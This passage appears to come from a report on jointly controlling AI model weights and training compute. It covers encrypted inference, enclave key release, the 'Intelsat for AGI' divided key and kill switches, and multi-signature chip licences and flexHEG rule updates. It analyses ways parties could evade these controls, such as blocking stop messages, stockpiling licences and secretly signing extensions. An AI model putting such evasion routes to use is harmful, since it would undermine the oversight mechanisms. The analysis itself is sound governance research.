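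Both systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable by the server. Fan and colleagues say that they do not protect the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would slow the model further, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more steps than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. These results show that homomorphic encryption can work with a real language model, but they do not measure how slowly one would run under joint control.

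When a party withdraws, the server can keep computing, but nobody can decrypt new answers. A threshold key would allow for some absences, as it does in signing. Because the same key decrypts both the answers and the weights, a dishonest server could pass off pieces of the encrypted model as answers and collect the decrypted weights. The parties would therefore need a way to check what they were decrypting. A busy service would also need far more decryptions than people could review, so each party would have to let software give its consent.

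### Releasing the key to protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that can prove which software it runs and hide data from the machine's owner. The weights are unencrypted inside it, so the processor can use ordinary arithmetic. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) calls the overhead of homomorphic encryption a barrier to its wide use for language models, and describes protected virtual machines with graphics processors as a more efficient alternative.

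Enclaves on ordinary processors are slower. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers speed them up by moving part of the model to a graphics processor outside the enclave. This can work for hiding the user's data. It would not work for parties who want to control the weights unless the graphics processor was also protected, because the part that moves contains most of the weights.

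In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for keeping weights encrypted on a customer's machines until those machines meet conditions set by the model's builder. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that it "protects the model from the customer". Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how the key is released:

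1. The protected software asks a *key broker*, the program that controls the decryption key, for a random challenge that works only once.
2. The processor signs a statement containing the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software and a fresh encryption key. Where the conditions require it, the graphics processor provides evidence too. This process is called *attestation*.
3. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that the manufacturer's certificates are still valid, and makes sure that the statement is recent.
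4. If everything matches the builder's conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that copy of the software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

OPAQUE says it carried out this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration does not reproduce that result, because it runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests checks the logic of the protocol but skips the cryptographic verification of the graphics processor, so passing it does not show that any particular machine keeps the weights secret. Even on real hardware, a valid signature does not rule out that an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks of this kind.

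The builder alone sets the conditions in the manifest as described, so it is not a form of shared control. To share control, five parties could each run a broker and hold one share of the weights' key, and each broker would send its share only after checking the enclave. The enclave could rebuild the key from three shares. Unlike in ordinary secret sharing, only the protected software would ever have the complete key. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues called shared governance through trusted execution environments hypothetical, and a system with one builder and one broker is not an example of it.

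Under such a scheme, any update to the protected software would change its fingerprint, so the brokers would not release keys to the new version until enough parties had approved it. Three of the five parties could hold up an urgent security fix by not responding. The chip manufacturer would also have a veto, although it holds none of the five shares. If it withdrew the certificates for a type of chip, the brokers would stop releasing keys to machines that use it.

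An older prototype gives the model's owner much tighter control. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, which the security company built with the institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The owner checks the attestation of an Intel enclave on the borrower's machine, then sends the model to it. Before each query, the enclave checks with the owner's server that the borrower has queries left in its allotment, which works as a small compute budget. If the owner switches off that server, every later query fails.

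AIGovTool shows that an off-switch of this kind can work on someone else's machine, but the demonstration covered only easy conditions. It used COVIDNet, a specialised medical model, on an ordinary processor, and a single owner made every decision. It did not test whether a borrower with physical access could extract the weights, which would make the off-switch useless. Another weakness is that a crash of the owner's server has the same effect as a deliberate shutdown.

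### How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

Suppose one party withdraws while a jointly controlled model is answering a user. Under model splitting or additive shares, the answer breaks off because the next token needs that party's computer. With a jointly held decryption key, the server finishes its calculation but nobody can read the result. With key release to protected hardware, the enclave already has the key and continues until its next authorisation check. That check comes at the next query in AIGovTool, but in other designs it could come at the end of the month or when the machine next restarts. If someone has already extracted the weights, the withdrawal never takes effect.

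An immediate veto makes the service fragile. If every run needs three parties and each is independently unreachable 1% of the time, the model is down for about 21 hours in a 30-day month. The enclave could instead require a new permission each week, which the parties could send at any time in the last two days of the old one. Short outages would then rarely matter, but a party with an urgent objection might have to wait a week for the model to stop.

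An emergency stop message that any party could send would not be a dependable addition to weekly permissions, because whoever operates the machine also controls its network connection and could block the message. The enclave receives nothing whether the message was blocked or never sent, so the only dependable stop is one that happens when permission doesn't arrive. A scheme built that way also stops when a party has merely lost its key or gone out of business.

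## The Intelsat for AGI proposal and its divided weights

The fairness of a split key depends on who holds the parts. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is unusually specific about the holders and gives a part to each of nine governments. It proposes a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". He describes the proposal as work in progress, does not currently plan to take it further, and expects many of the details to be wrong.

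### Members and purpose

The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the AI under contract.

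Members would promise not to train large models outside the project without its approval. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models. The project would cut all other countries out of trade in AI.

MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from the project's monopoly, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it, and from shared control, which would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship with the help of AI. He has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people intend.

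### How the votes work

Each member's voting power would depend on its stake in the project. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for all countries in good standing. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies that invested would get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds (six) of the nine founding members.

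MacAskill confines other countries' influence to these few decisions mainly because he doubts that the United States would join on any other terms. The United States leads in AI and could build AGI without partners. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that bureaucracy is less likely to slow the project if the United States runs it day to day. The hope is that a veto over the most dangerous decisions gives the allies most of the protection they need.

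That depends on which decisions are on the list. It does not include choosing the software that handles the keys or the people who run the data centres. The United States would make both choices as ordinary decisions, and could use them to weaken the checks on its own power.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal protects the allies less than the proposal does. It keeps the two-thirds vote but drops the requirement that six founders agree. It also doesn't explain how to count stakes that carry no vote. If only the founders' stakes counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could make every major decision alone. If all stakes counted and nobody outside the founding group voted in favour, the United States would need almost every ally. If the other eight founders had equal stakes, losing one would leave 65.1%, slightly less than two-thirds.

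### Whether the key matches the votes

MacAskill wants the project to encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founding member a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggest Shamir's method, which would make the rule a 6-of-9 threshold. The draft treaty does not mention keys, so a government that signed it would have no duty to keep its part safe, to use it after a vote, or to pass it on.

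The table compares this threshold with two alternatives. It reuses the earlier assumption that each holder independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable.

| Parts needed | Can members open the weights without the US? | Smallest groups that can block | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | No | Any one member | 37% |
| Any six | Yes | Any four members | 0.06% |
| The US part and any five others | No | The US alone, or any four others | 5% |

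If the key needed all nine parts, New Zealand, with less than 2% of the votes, could block a decision that the other eight had approved.

If any six parts are enough to open the weights, no single member can block access, but six members could also do so without the United States. Those six would have about 11% of the votes and could not win even an ordinary vote, because all the other voters combined could not outvote the United States. They would also need the encrypted file and enough computers to run the model, but they would probably have both, because half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

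MacAskill's stated reason for encrypting the weights is that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. A 6-of-9 key helps with that, since the United States would still need five partners to decrypt a stored copy. But it doesn't prevent six allies from decrypting the weights without the United States.

The voting rule effectively requires the United States and at least five other founders to agree to any major decision. A key that needs the US part and any five others would match this part of the rule. The United States would find it no easier to act alone than under the 6-of-9 threshold, but its allies could no longer act without it. An American government asked to join would probably insist on this version.

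A key held only by founders cannot match the rest of the voting rule. The United States and five allies with equal stakes would have 61.4% of the votes, so they would need support from other countries to reach two-thirds, but they could use the key without that support. To match the rule, the project would have to issue parts of the key to new investors and change the parts whenever stakes changed hands.

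The key requirement also applies to some decisions that the voting rule leaves to the United States. Moving a model to a new data centre, or restarting it after a power cut, may require decrypting it again. If six governments must approve each decryption, they would also have to approve routine maintenance. The project could avoid this by letting protected hardware store the key after the first approval, but members could then withdraw their consent only after a delay.

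### If the US part is lost

Making the US part mandatory creates a single point of failure. If the United States lost its part, the other eight could not open the weights, even if the US government wanted them to. Training a replacement could be extremely expensive. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

The US part could be lost by accident, but a president could also destroy it deliberately. The same president or the next one can reverse a vote against deployment, whereas destroying the part makes the refusal permanent.

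Keeping several copies of the US part would guard against accidents but make theft easier. A better method gives the United States four shares and each of the eight other founders one, and requires nine of the twelve to open the weights. The United States and any five other founders have enough shares. The United States and four others have only eight, as do all the other founders together without the United States.

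If the United States stores its four shares separately and loses one, it needs six allies instead of five to open the weights. If it loses two, it needs seven, and if it loses three, it needs all eight. If it loses all four, the weights can no longer be opened. Separate storage protects against a fire in one building, but not against a government that refuses to take part or orders its staff to destroy every share.

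### The kill switches

The key does not protect weights that are already decrypted. If the United States seized a data centre while a model was running there, it might be able to copy the weights or keep using them. MacAskill therefore wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can access.

He does not specify whether one leader could use the switch alone. If so, each founder could veto running the model, regardless of the voting rule. Suppose eight members vote to deploy a model and South Korea votes against. South Korea would lose the vote and could not block decryption under the 6-of-9 key, but its president could still turn the model off.

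If turning off the machines erased the decrypted weights from their memory, restarting the model would need six parts of the key. A single member could use the switch to stop the model, and any four could then keep it off by withholding their parts.

Nine independent switches also increase the risk of a shutdown caused by accident or hacking. If each switch has a 1% chance per year of causing one, the chance of at least one such shutdown is nearly 9% a year. Requiring any four members to act together would reduce this risk and match the voting rule, under which four founders can already block a major decision. But if the United States were seizing the data centres, three allies would have to find a fourth before they could respond.

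A switch also probably would not work in the case it is meant for, because half of the project's computing power would be on US soil, where the United States could block the stop signal. Expiring permissions would avoid this weakness but cause more accidental shutdowns.

MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept kill switches, and suggests a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's AI chips and could destroy its own share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If the United States owned half the chips and the other eight founders split the rest equally, one ally could destroy about 6% of the total, and all eight together could destroy half, leaving the United States with the other half.

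No ally has a veto under this version. A country that destroys its chips loses its own investment, so this power is a poor tool for extracting small concessions. Using it could slow down a US takeover but not stop it.

### Voting and withdrawal in the original Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) explains that the United States accepted weaker long-term control of Intelsat in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. The first treaty, the 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes. On fourteen important matters, however, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed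 some European support on these matters.

The treaty also had a way to break deadlocks. If the members had not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches after sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan. Shamir's method has no such time limit, so a key that needs six parts still needs six after sixty days, unless someone has kept a spare part to release then.

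The permanent treaty, which the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in 1973. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The largest member therefore could not block a decision that nearly all the others supported.

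MacAskill's voting rule resembles the 1964 treaty, in which nothing could pass without the United States. His 6-of-9 key is closer to the permanent treaty, because any six of the nine founders can use it.

Under both treaties, a country could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, and under the permanent one it lost its voting rights as soon as the notice arrived. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and ceased to be a member on 10 December. If a country broke its obligations, members could also expel it by treating it as having withdrawn.

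A country that gives notice of withdrawal loses its vote but still has its part of the key in its vault. Founders could leave Intelsat for AGI one by one and refuse to use their parts. With seven founders left, five could satisfy the two-thirds rule for founders, but opening the weights would still take six parts. With six left, four would be enough for the vote, but any one of the six could prevent the weights from being opened. With only five left, they could not open the weights at all.

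If three former members used their parts, they could decrypt the weights with three current members, even though those three would lose any vote among the remaining founders. Neither the proposal nor the treaty makes anyone responsible for replacing a departed member's part. The treaty is temporary. Permanent arrangements are due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner, and the treaty has no plan for who would hold the keys after that.

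### Whether sharing would spread the technology

An international project gives spies more governments to infiltrate and more buildings to break into. MacAskill lists weaker information security as a disadvantage compared with a US-only project. Hadshar leaves open how a project could share useful technology while holding back the most dangerous kinds.

The original Intelsat is a poor guide here because it gave members free access to inventions and technical data. Hadshar suggests limiting full access to a small founding group and giving later members less. The Five Eyes countries in MacAskill's founding group also have long experience of sharing secrets. He hopes that giving countries outside the project some of its profits would reduce their reasons to steal from it, and that a monopoly would make the weights easier to secure.

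Splitting the key also answers part of the objection, because a spy would need key parts from six governments to decrypt a stored copy. The data centres are a greater risk, because the weights must be usable wherever the model runs, and a thief can choose the least secure site. The project could run its most capable model in only one or two countries, but those countries would then have physical control of the machines. If one of them was the United States, the allies would rely on the kill switches to stop the kind of takeover that MacAskill designed the divided key to prevent.

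## Training licences that several parties must sign

MacAskill's divided key would control a model only after its developers had trained it. Other researchers have proposed sharing control earlier, with AI chips that will not carry out a large training run until several parties have signed a licence for it. The scheme is still a proposal, although some of its parts resemble features that chips already have.

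### A shared start switch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a "start switch" for AI training that several parties would control together. Chip makers would modify their chips to begin a training job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. These parties could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they could also vote on large jobs that run a finished model. The paper calls the idea speculative and says that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

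Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's main authors, later included joint approval in a proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which he describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). Member states would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed agreed safeguards. Joint approval is one of several chip features he lists for the third of four phases, after a chip registry and random audits. All parties would have to approve a training run, which he compares to distributing a veto. He thinks this would also deter smuggling, because a smuggled chip would be useless without the signatures.

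Sastry and his co-authors are unsure whether so many vetoes would be good. Joint approval would make it harder for one developer to take a step that affects everyone, but it would also give each signatory enormous power over technical progress. They note that well-meant vetoes have blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve.

Signatories also need details of a training run to judge it, and some of those details are trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing anything else about it.

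### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The same paper compares joint approval to *permissive action links*, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people unlock it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly compares joint approval to the two-person rule for nuclear launches. Both rules prevent a mistaken or malicious person from acting alone.

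A training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, unlike a weapon, which stays locked until an order that may never come. If the parties sign only at the start, they cannot stop the run if testers find a dangerous ability in the third week. To keep control, they have to renew their approval repeatedly, and a signer may be unavailable at any renewal.

If three parties must all sign each approval and each party is unavailable 5% of the time, a training run that needs one approval has a 14% chance of delay, while a run that needs three approvals has a 37% chance.

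Waiting is also more expensive for a developer than for an army with a locked weapon. Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at about $5.60 an hour, so 10,000 idle chips would cost about $1.3 million a day. The people who unlock a nuclear weapon usually serve one government, which can replace them if they do not answer, but no single government could replace the signatories to an international agreement.

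### How a chip licence works

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into three parts. A *licence* states how much work a chip may do, a *meter* counts the work, and a *throttling action* slows or stops the chip when it reaches the licensed amount. The system is called *offline licensing* because the chip does not need an internet connection. Its owner can get a licence elsewhere and carry it to the chip on a storage device.

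A detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It needs only an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and works as follows:

1. The regulator creates a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip uses the regulator's public key to check the signature. It also checks that the licence is meant for this chip and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
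3. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

RAND's version of offline licensing has a different last step, which Ansari describes as cutting a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra processor features for paying customers.

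Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Cycles are easy to count, but they show only how long a chip has run, not what it has computed. A developer could therefore get a licence for one training run and use it for another. Sastry and Belfield want the parties to approve a particular job, but this design can't restrict a licence to that job.

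The firmware design is also vulnerable to people who can tamper with the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip. Each block controls some essential function, such as addition or data routing, and has its own allowance. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

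Both designs could require several signatures. In the firmware paper, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence, mainly so that someone who stole a single key could not issue licences. The later paper recommends a similar rule for protecting the keys and leaves fuller joint-approval schemes to future work.

In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 security blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. On those figures, 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day, and three signatories would have to produce 60 million signatures. No one could examine these individually. Each signatory would approve the run once and have a server sign licences until told otherwise, so a signatory's signatures might stop simply because its server had broken.

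### A signatory falls silent on day 20

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸. The planned training run needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a regulator, an auditor and an international body must all sign each allowance of 10²⁵ operations. One allowance lasts 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the run needs three allowances and should take 87 days.

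On day 20, the developer asks for the second allowance. The regulator and the international body sign, but the auditor does not answer. The chips keep running because they have used only 69% of the first allowance, which leaves the developer about nine days to reach the auditor.

A power failure could shorten those nine days, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip that loses power also loses the allowance left in its meter. If the power failed on day 24, the chips would need new licences immediately, almost five days before the first allowance should have run out. Under the firmware design each licence names one chip, so a spare brought in on day 22 to replace a broken chip could not run unless the signatories had already licensed it.

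The developer could protect itself against an auditor who never replies by keeping spare licences. One extra allowance would let the run continue until day 58, but it would do so even if the auditor had found something dangerous and wanted to stop the run. Petrie treats such stockpiling as an attack and suggests that regulators ask for proof that chips have used their old licences before issuing new ones.

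### Stopping, slowing down or continuing

If the auditor still has not responded on day 29, the time needed to finish the remaining 2 × 10²⁵ operations depends on what the chips do without a licence. The table shows this time under four rules.

| Rule at expiry | Time to finish the run | Who gains from the auditor's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No progress until the auditor signs | Opponents of the run and rival developers |
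| Fall to 1% of normal speed | About 16 years | Opponents of the run and rival developers |
| Fall to half speed | About 116 days | Opponents and rivals, but only for a time |
| Continue at full speed | About 58 days | The developer |

The stop rule gives the auditor the most bargaining power. The developer can save a copy of the partly trained model and resume later, but it pays $1.3 million a day for idle chips. It would save money by paying the auditor $10 million to avoid a delay of more than eight days. The stop rule also works best as a safety measure, because an auditor with a sincere objection has the same power.

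RAND's 1% limit would in effect stop a training run. If 10,000 chips were cut to half speed, the developer could make up the loss by running 20,000, provided the extra chips were also allowed half speed without a licence. At 1%, it would need a million. Allowing 1% rather than nothing matters more for chips needed for other work, because their owners can still use them for small tasks.

A lower limit could also apply only to what makes large training runs possible. O'Gara and colleagues mention throttling one capability, such as memory transfers, while leaving others alone. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which describes proposed hardware controls, lists a licence requirement for computations in a certain size range. If the limit stopped large runs but left the chips free to answer users' questions, the auditor's silence would not interrupt a service people depend on, so the auditor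 would have less to bargain with.

If chips keep running at full speed after their licence expires, the auditor cannot stop them by withholding its signature. It would have to send a signed refusal, which the developer could block like any other stop message. Stolen chips would also keep working, which would defeat the original purpose of licensing.

A *timeout rule* would let the other two parties sign without the auditor if it failed to answer within a set period. If that period were seven days from the request, they could issue the second allowance on day 27 and the run would continue without a break. A fourteen-day period would make them wait until day 34, leaving the chips idle for about five days at a cost of nearly $7 million. A developer facing a fourteen-day timeout should therefore request its next allowance by day 14.

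Someone also has to establish that the auditor did not reply. A meter that counts work does not measure how many days have passed, so the chips would need a trustworthy clock or would have to rely on the other parties' reports. Those parties could report that the auditor had not replied when it had refused. A public record of requests and replies would expose the lie, but perhaps only after the chips had accepted the licence. The scheme could instead name a custodian to sign for a silent party, but the custodian could abuse that power in a similar way.

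A timeout also benefits anyone who can stop a signatory from responding. An attacker who wanted the run to continue could take the auditor's servers offline for a week, and a government could detain the auditor's staff.

### Locking the trained model

A developer whose chips stopped on day 29 might copy the partly trained model to chips that needed no licence and finish the run there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes *model locking*, a proposal that would prevent this. Secure processors would encrypt the weights during training, including any part that left a chip. The developer could train and test the model on authorised chips, but could not use the weights elsewhere until an outside body released a decryption key. Several parties could hold that key jointly.

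If the weights were locked and a key holder stayed silent, or the parties could not agree to release the key, customers might have to wait for the model, and outside researchers could not study the weights on their own machines. The developer could still use the model internally. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that locking does not stop the laboratory from misusing its own model, and recommend combining it with limits on computation. Locking is therefore a poor defence against a company's leaders, who might be content to keep the strongest model to themselves.

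If the key holders permanently lost their key, the developer could keep using the model only as long as it had authorised chips. It could not move the model to newer, unauthorised chips, even if everyone wanted it to.

### How close this is to working

In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms for controlling AI, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", after reviewing the research on each. Joint control of training runs was the only one graded solely as speculative, the lowest grade, for concepts with no clear path to being built. The others marked speculative, such as limits on the connections between chips, also had a version or an aspect with a better grade.

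Ansari reports that no prototype exists. The open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what to do when a signatory does not respond. An unresponsive signatory, like the auditor on day 20, is the most likely cause of a deadlock, and the proposals have yet to settle how to handle one.

Banks and cryptocurrency firms can already require several parties to sign a transaction, but Ansari says licensing enforced by hardware still needs research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chip makers started now, such controls might not be common for five and a half to eight years.

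A firmware version could arrive sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a rough proof of concept in three months, and that existing chips might support licensing within a year. He acknowledged that he lacked details of how the chips work, and the design would remain open to physical attack. It could be good enough for a regulator dealing with companies that mostly obey the law, but not for rival governments that expect each other to cheat.

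### Who could switch off whose chips

Countries that import AI chips have a strong reason to reject any licence that another country can withhold. The states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, could shut down data centres abroad by not renewing the centres' licences. Ansari considers this objection political and doubts that better engineering can remove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many of these proposals take as a model, works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

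The usual reply is to spread the authority among several governments. Ansari mentions two versions, one in which several countries must agree before chips are disabled, and another in which all or most of a group of governments must approve certain training runs. Requiring more governments to agree makes it harder to disable chips, but with expiring licences it makes a shutdown easier, because fewer governments need to withhold approval for the licences to run out.

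Suppose five governments issue the licences. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing, so an importing country that feared one foreign off-switch would now face several. If three must sign, a shutdown requires three governments to refuse. If one signature is enough, a shutdown requires all five to refuse, but any government could license a dangerous run by itself.

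A 3-of-5 rule is the best of these answers to the importing countries' objection. The United States would be harder to persuade, because three other governments could license a training run it opposed. Belfield's version, which requires every party's approval, would protect the United States from being outvoted but would do little to reassure importing countries.

The signatories may also have less power than the voting rule suggests. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any newer version that its manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could replace those keys in an update, or its home government could order it to. Petrie's security blocks prevent this because the public keys are built permanently into the circuit. But existing chips then can't accept a new signatory's own key, even when an old signatory has lost its key.

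## AI chips whose rules change only by joint signature

Developers who depend on expiring licences need new signatures repeatedly during a long training run. Under another proposal, the parties would instead sign a set of rules. Each AI chip would apply the rules to every job by itself and accept new rules only with the required signatures.

The idea, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* or flexHEG, comes from the researcher David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025. An appendix to the third part works through several kinds of deadlock that other hardware proposals leave open.

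### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a *guarantee processor*, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes. The guarantee processor could block a training run that exceeded a set number of calculations or whose model had failed a safety test. To apply a limit across thousands of chips, each guarantee processor counts the computation behind its chip's results and sends the count with the data.

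If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys. The mechanism can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Governments that distrust each other's hardware could each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors gave different results. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to break the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this could be affordable even if it doubled the cost of the protections from 5% to 10%. But the pair works like a 2-of-2 threshold, so a fault in either processor would lock the chip even if all the governments agreed.

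FlexHEG is still a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) estimated that a large research effort could deploy a version on existing kinds of hardware in two to four years if it was easy to fit. If chip makers had to build the protections into new chips, it estimated that those chips would take about four to eight years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

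### How a chip checks new rules

The manufacturer would store the public keys of the *approvers*, probably major states or groups of states, in the guarantee processor during assembly. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking an update:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the file that contains the new rules.
2. It ignores any signature from someone who is not on its list of approvers, and any second signature from the same approver.
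3. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint and the approver's public key.
4. It accepts the file once it has counted enough valid signatures. Otherwise it keeps its old rules.

An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) calls this a "quorum to change the quorum".

### Unanimity, expiry and extensions

Aarne and Petrie start from a simple design in which every approver must sign a change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires, for example after three months, and a chip whose version has expired locks until it gets a new one. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

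Requiring every approver to sign makes it hard for one group of countries to write rules against another. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be, because it won't sign anything stricter. Adding approvers tends to make the rules looser and the negotiations slower. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small number of powerful approvers, and suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

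Expiry forces chip owners to install new rules. Without it, an owner who disliked an update could skip it. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps a month at first, while engineers are still finding bugs, and longer once the software is stable.

Dalrymple wants the approvers to be able to change the rules perhaps every ten minutes, so they can respond to an emergency. But an owner can block an urgent update until the installed version expires, so the approvers could force everyone to comply within ten minutes only if each version lasted ten minutes or less. They would then have to issue about 13,000 versions or extensions every three months, and a short failure of their servers would lock every chip.

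Extensions keep the chips from locking if negotiations over the next version fail. Without them, any approver could refuse to sign that version and demand concessions from everyone whose chips were about to lock.

### A deadlock among three approvers

Suppose A, B and C are the approvers, and any two can extend the current version. Version 1 expires on 31 March. In February, B and C propose version 2, which halves the size of the largest training run the chips will allow. A refuses to sign. On 20 March, B and C extend version 1 until 30 June, and all the chips keep working.

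A got what it wanted, because the old limit still applies. B and C could have let version 1 expire, but that would have locked their own chips as well as A's. The power to extend stops A from shutting everyone down, but A can still veto any change to the rules.

In May, B joins A, and they announce that they will sign nothing more until C gives them its best model. C cannot extend version 1 alone, so every chip in all three countries locks on 30 June.

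A and B also lose the use of their chips, so C may not believe the threat. The threat is more credible if A and B depend less on AI than C does, or have plenty of older chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie do not specify whether an extension can revive a version that has already expired. If it can, C needs to persuade only one of the others in order to restart the chips. Otherwise, all three have to agree on a new version while their data centres stand idle.

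### Secret extensions

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can keep the old rules in force and who can lock the chips. With three approvers, that number can be one, two or three.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the old rules running | Who can lock every chip |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any approver | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
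| Three | Only all three together | Any approver |

Requiring only one signature for an extension would have protected C, but it makes cheating easy. Suppose new research shows that smaller models are more dangerous than anyone had thought, and A, B and C all sign a version 2 with a lower limit on training. A then secretly signs an extension of version 1 and loads it onto the chips in one of its data centres. The chips accept the extension because it is valid and they cannot detect that version 2 exists. A keeps training up to the old limit while B and C obey the new one.

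If an extension needs more signatures, A has to find accomplices, but a smaller group can threaten to lock the chips by refusing to sign. Adding approvers eases the problem. With seven approvers and majority rule, it takes four of them to extend the old rules or to lock the chips. But each of the seven can then veto new rules.

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which chips regularly need a new licence that states the oldest version of the rules they may run. A licence that still allows version 1 has much the same effect as extending version 1. The approvers could let a different group from the one that writes the rules issue the licences, but whoever issued them could still cheat or withhold them.

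### Catching or preventing double signing

A chip could prove which version it is running by signing a statement that B and C can check. It would also need *rollback protection*, which stops it from going back to an older version. Otherwise A could install version 2, show the proof to B and C, and then return to version 1.

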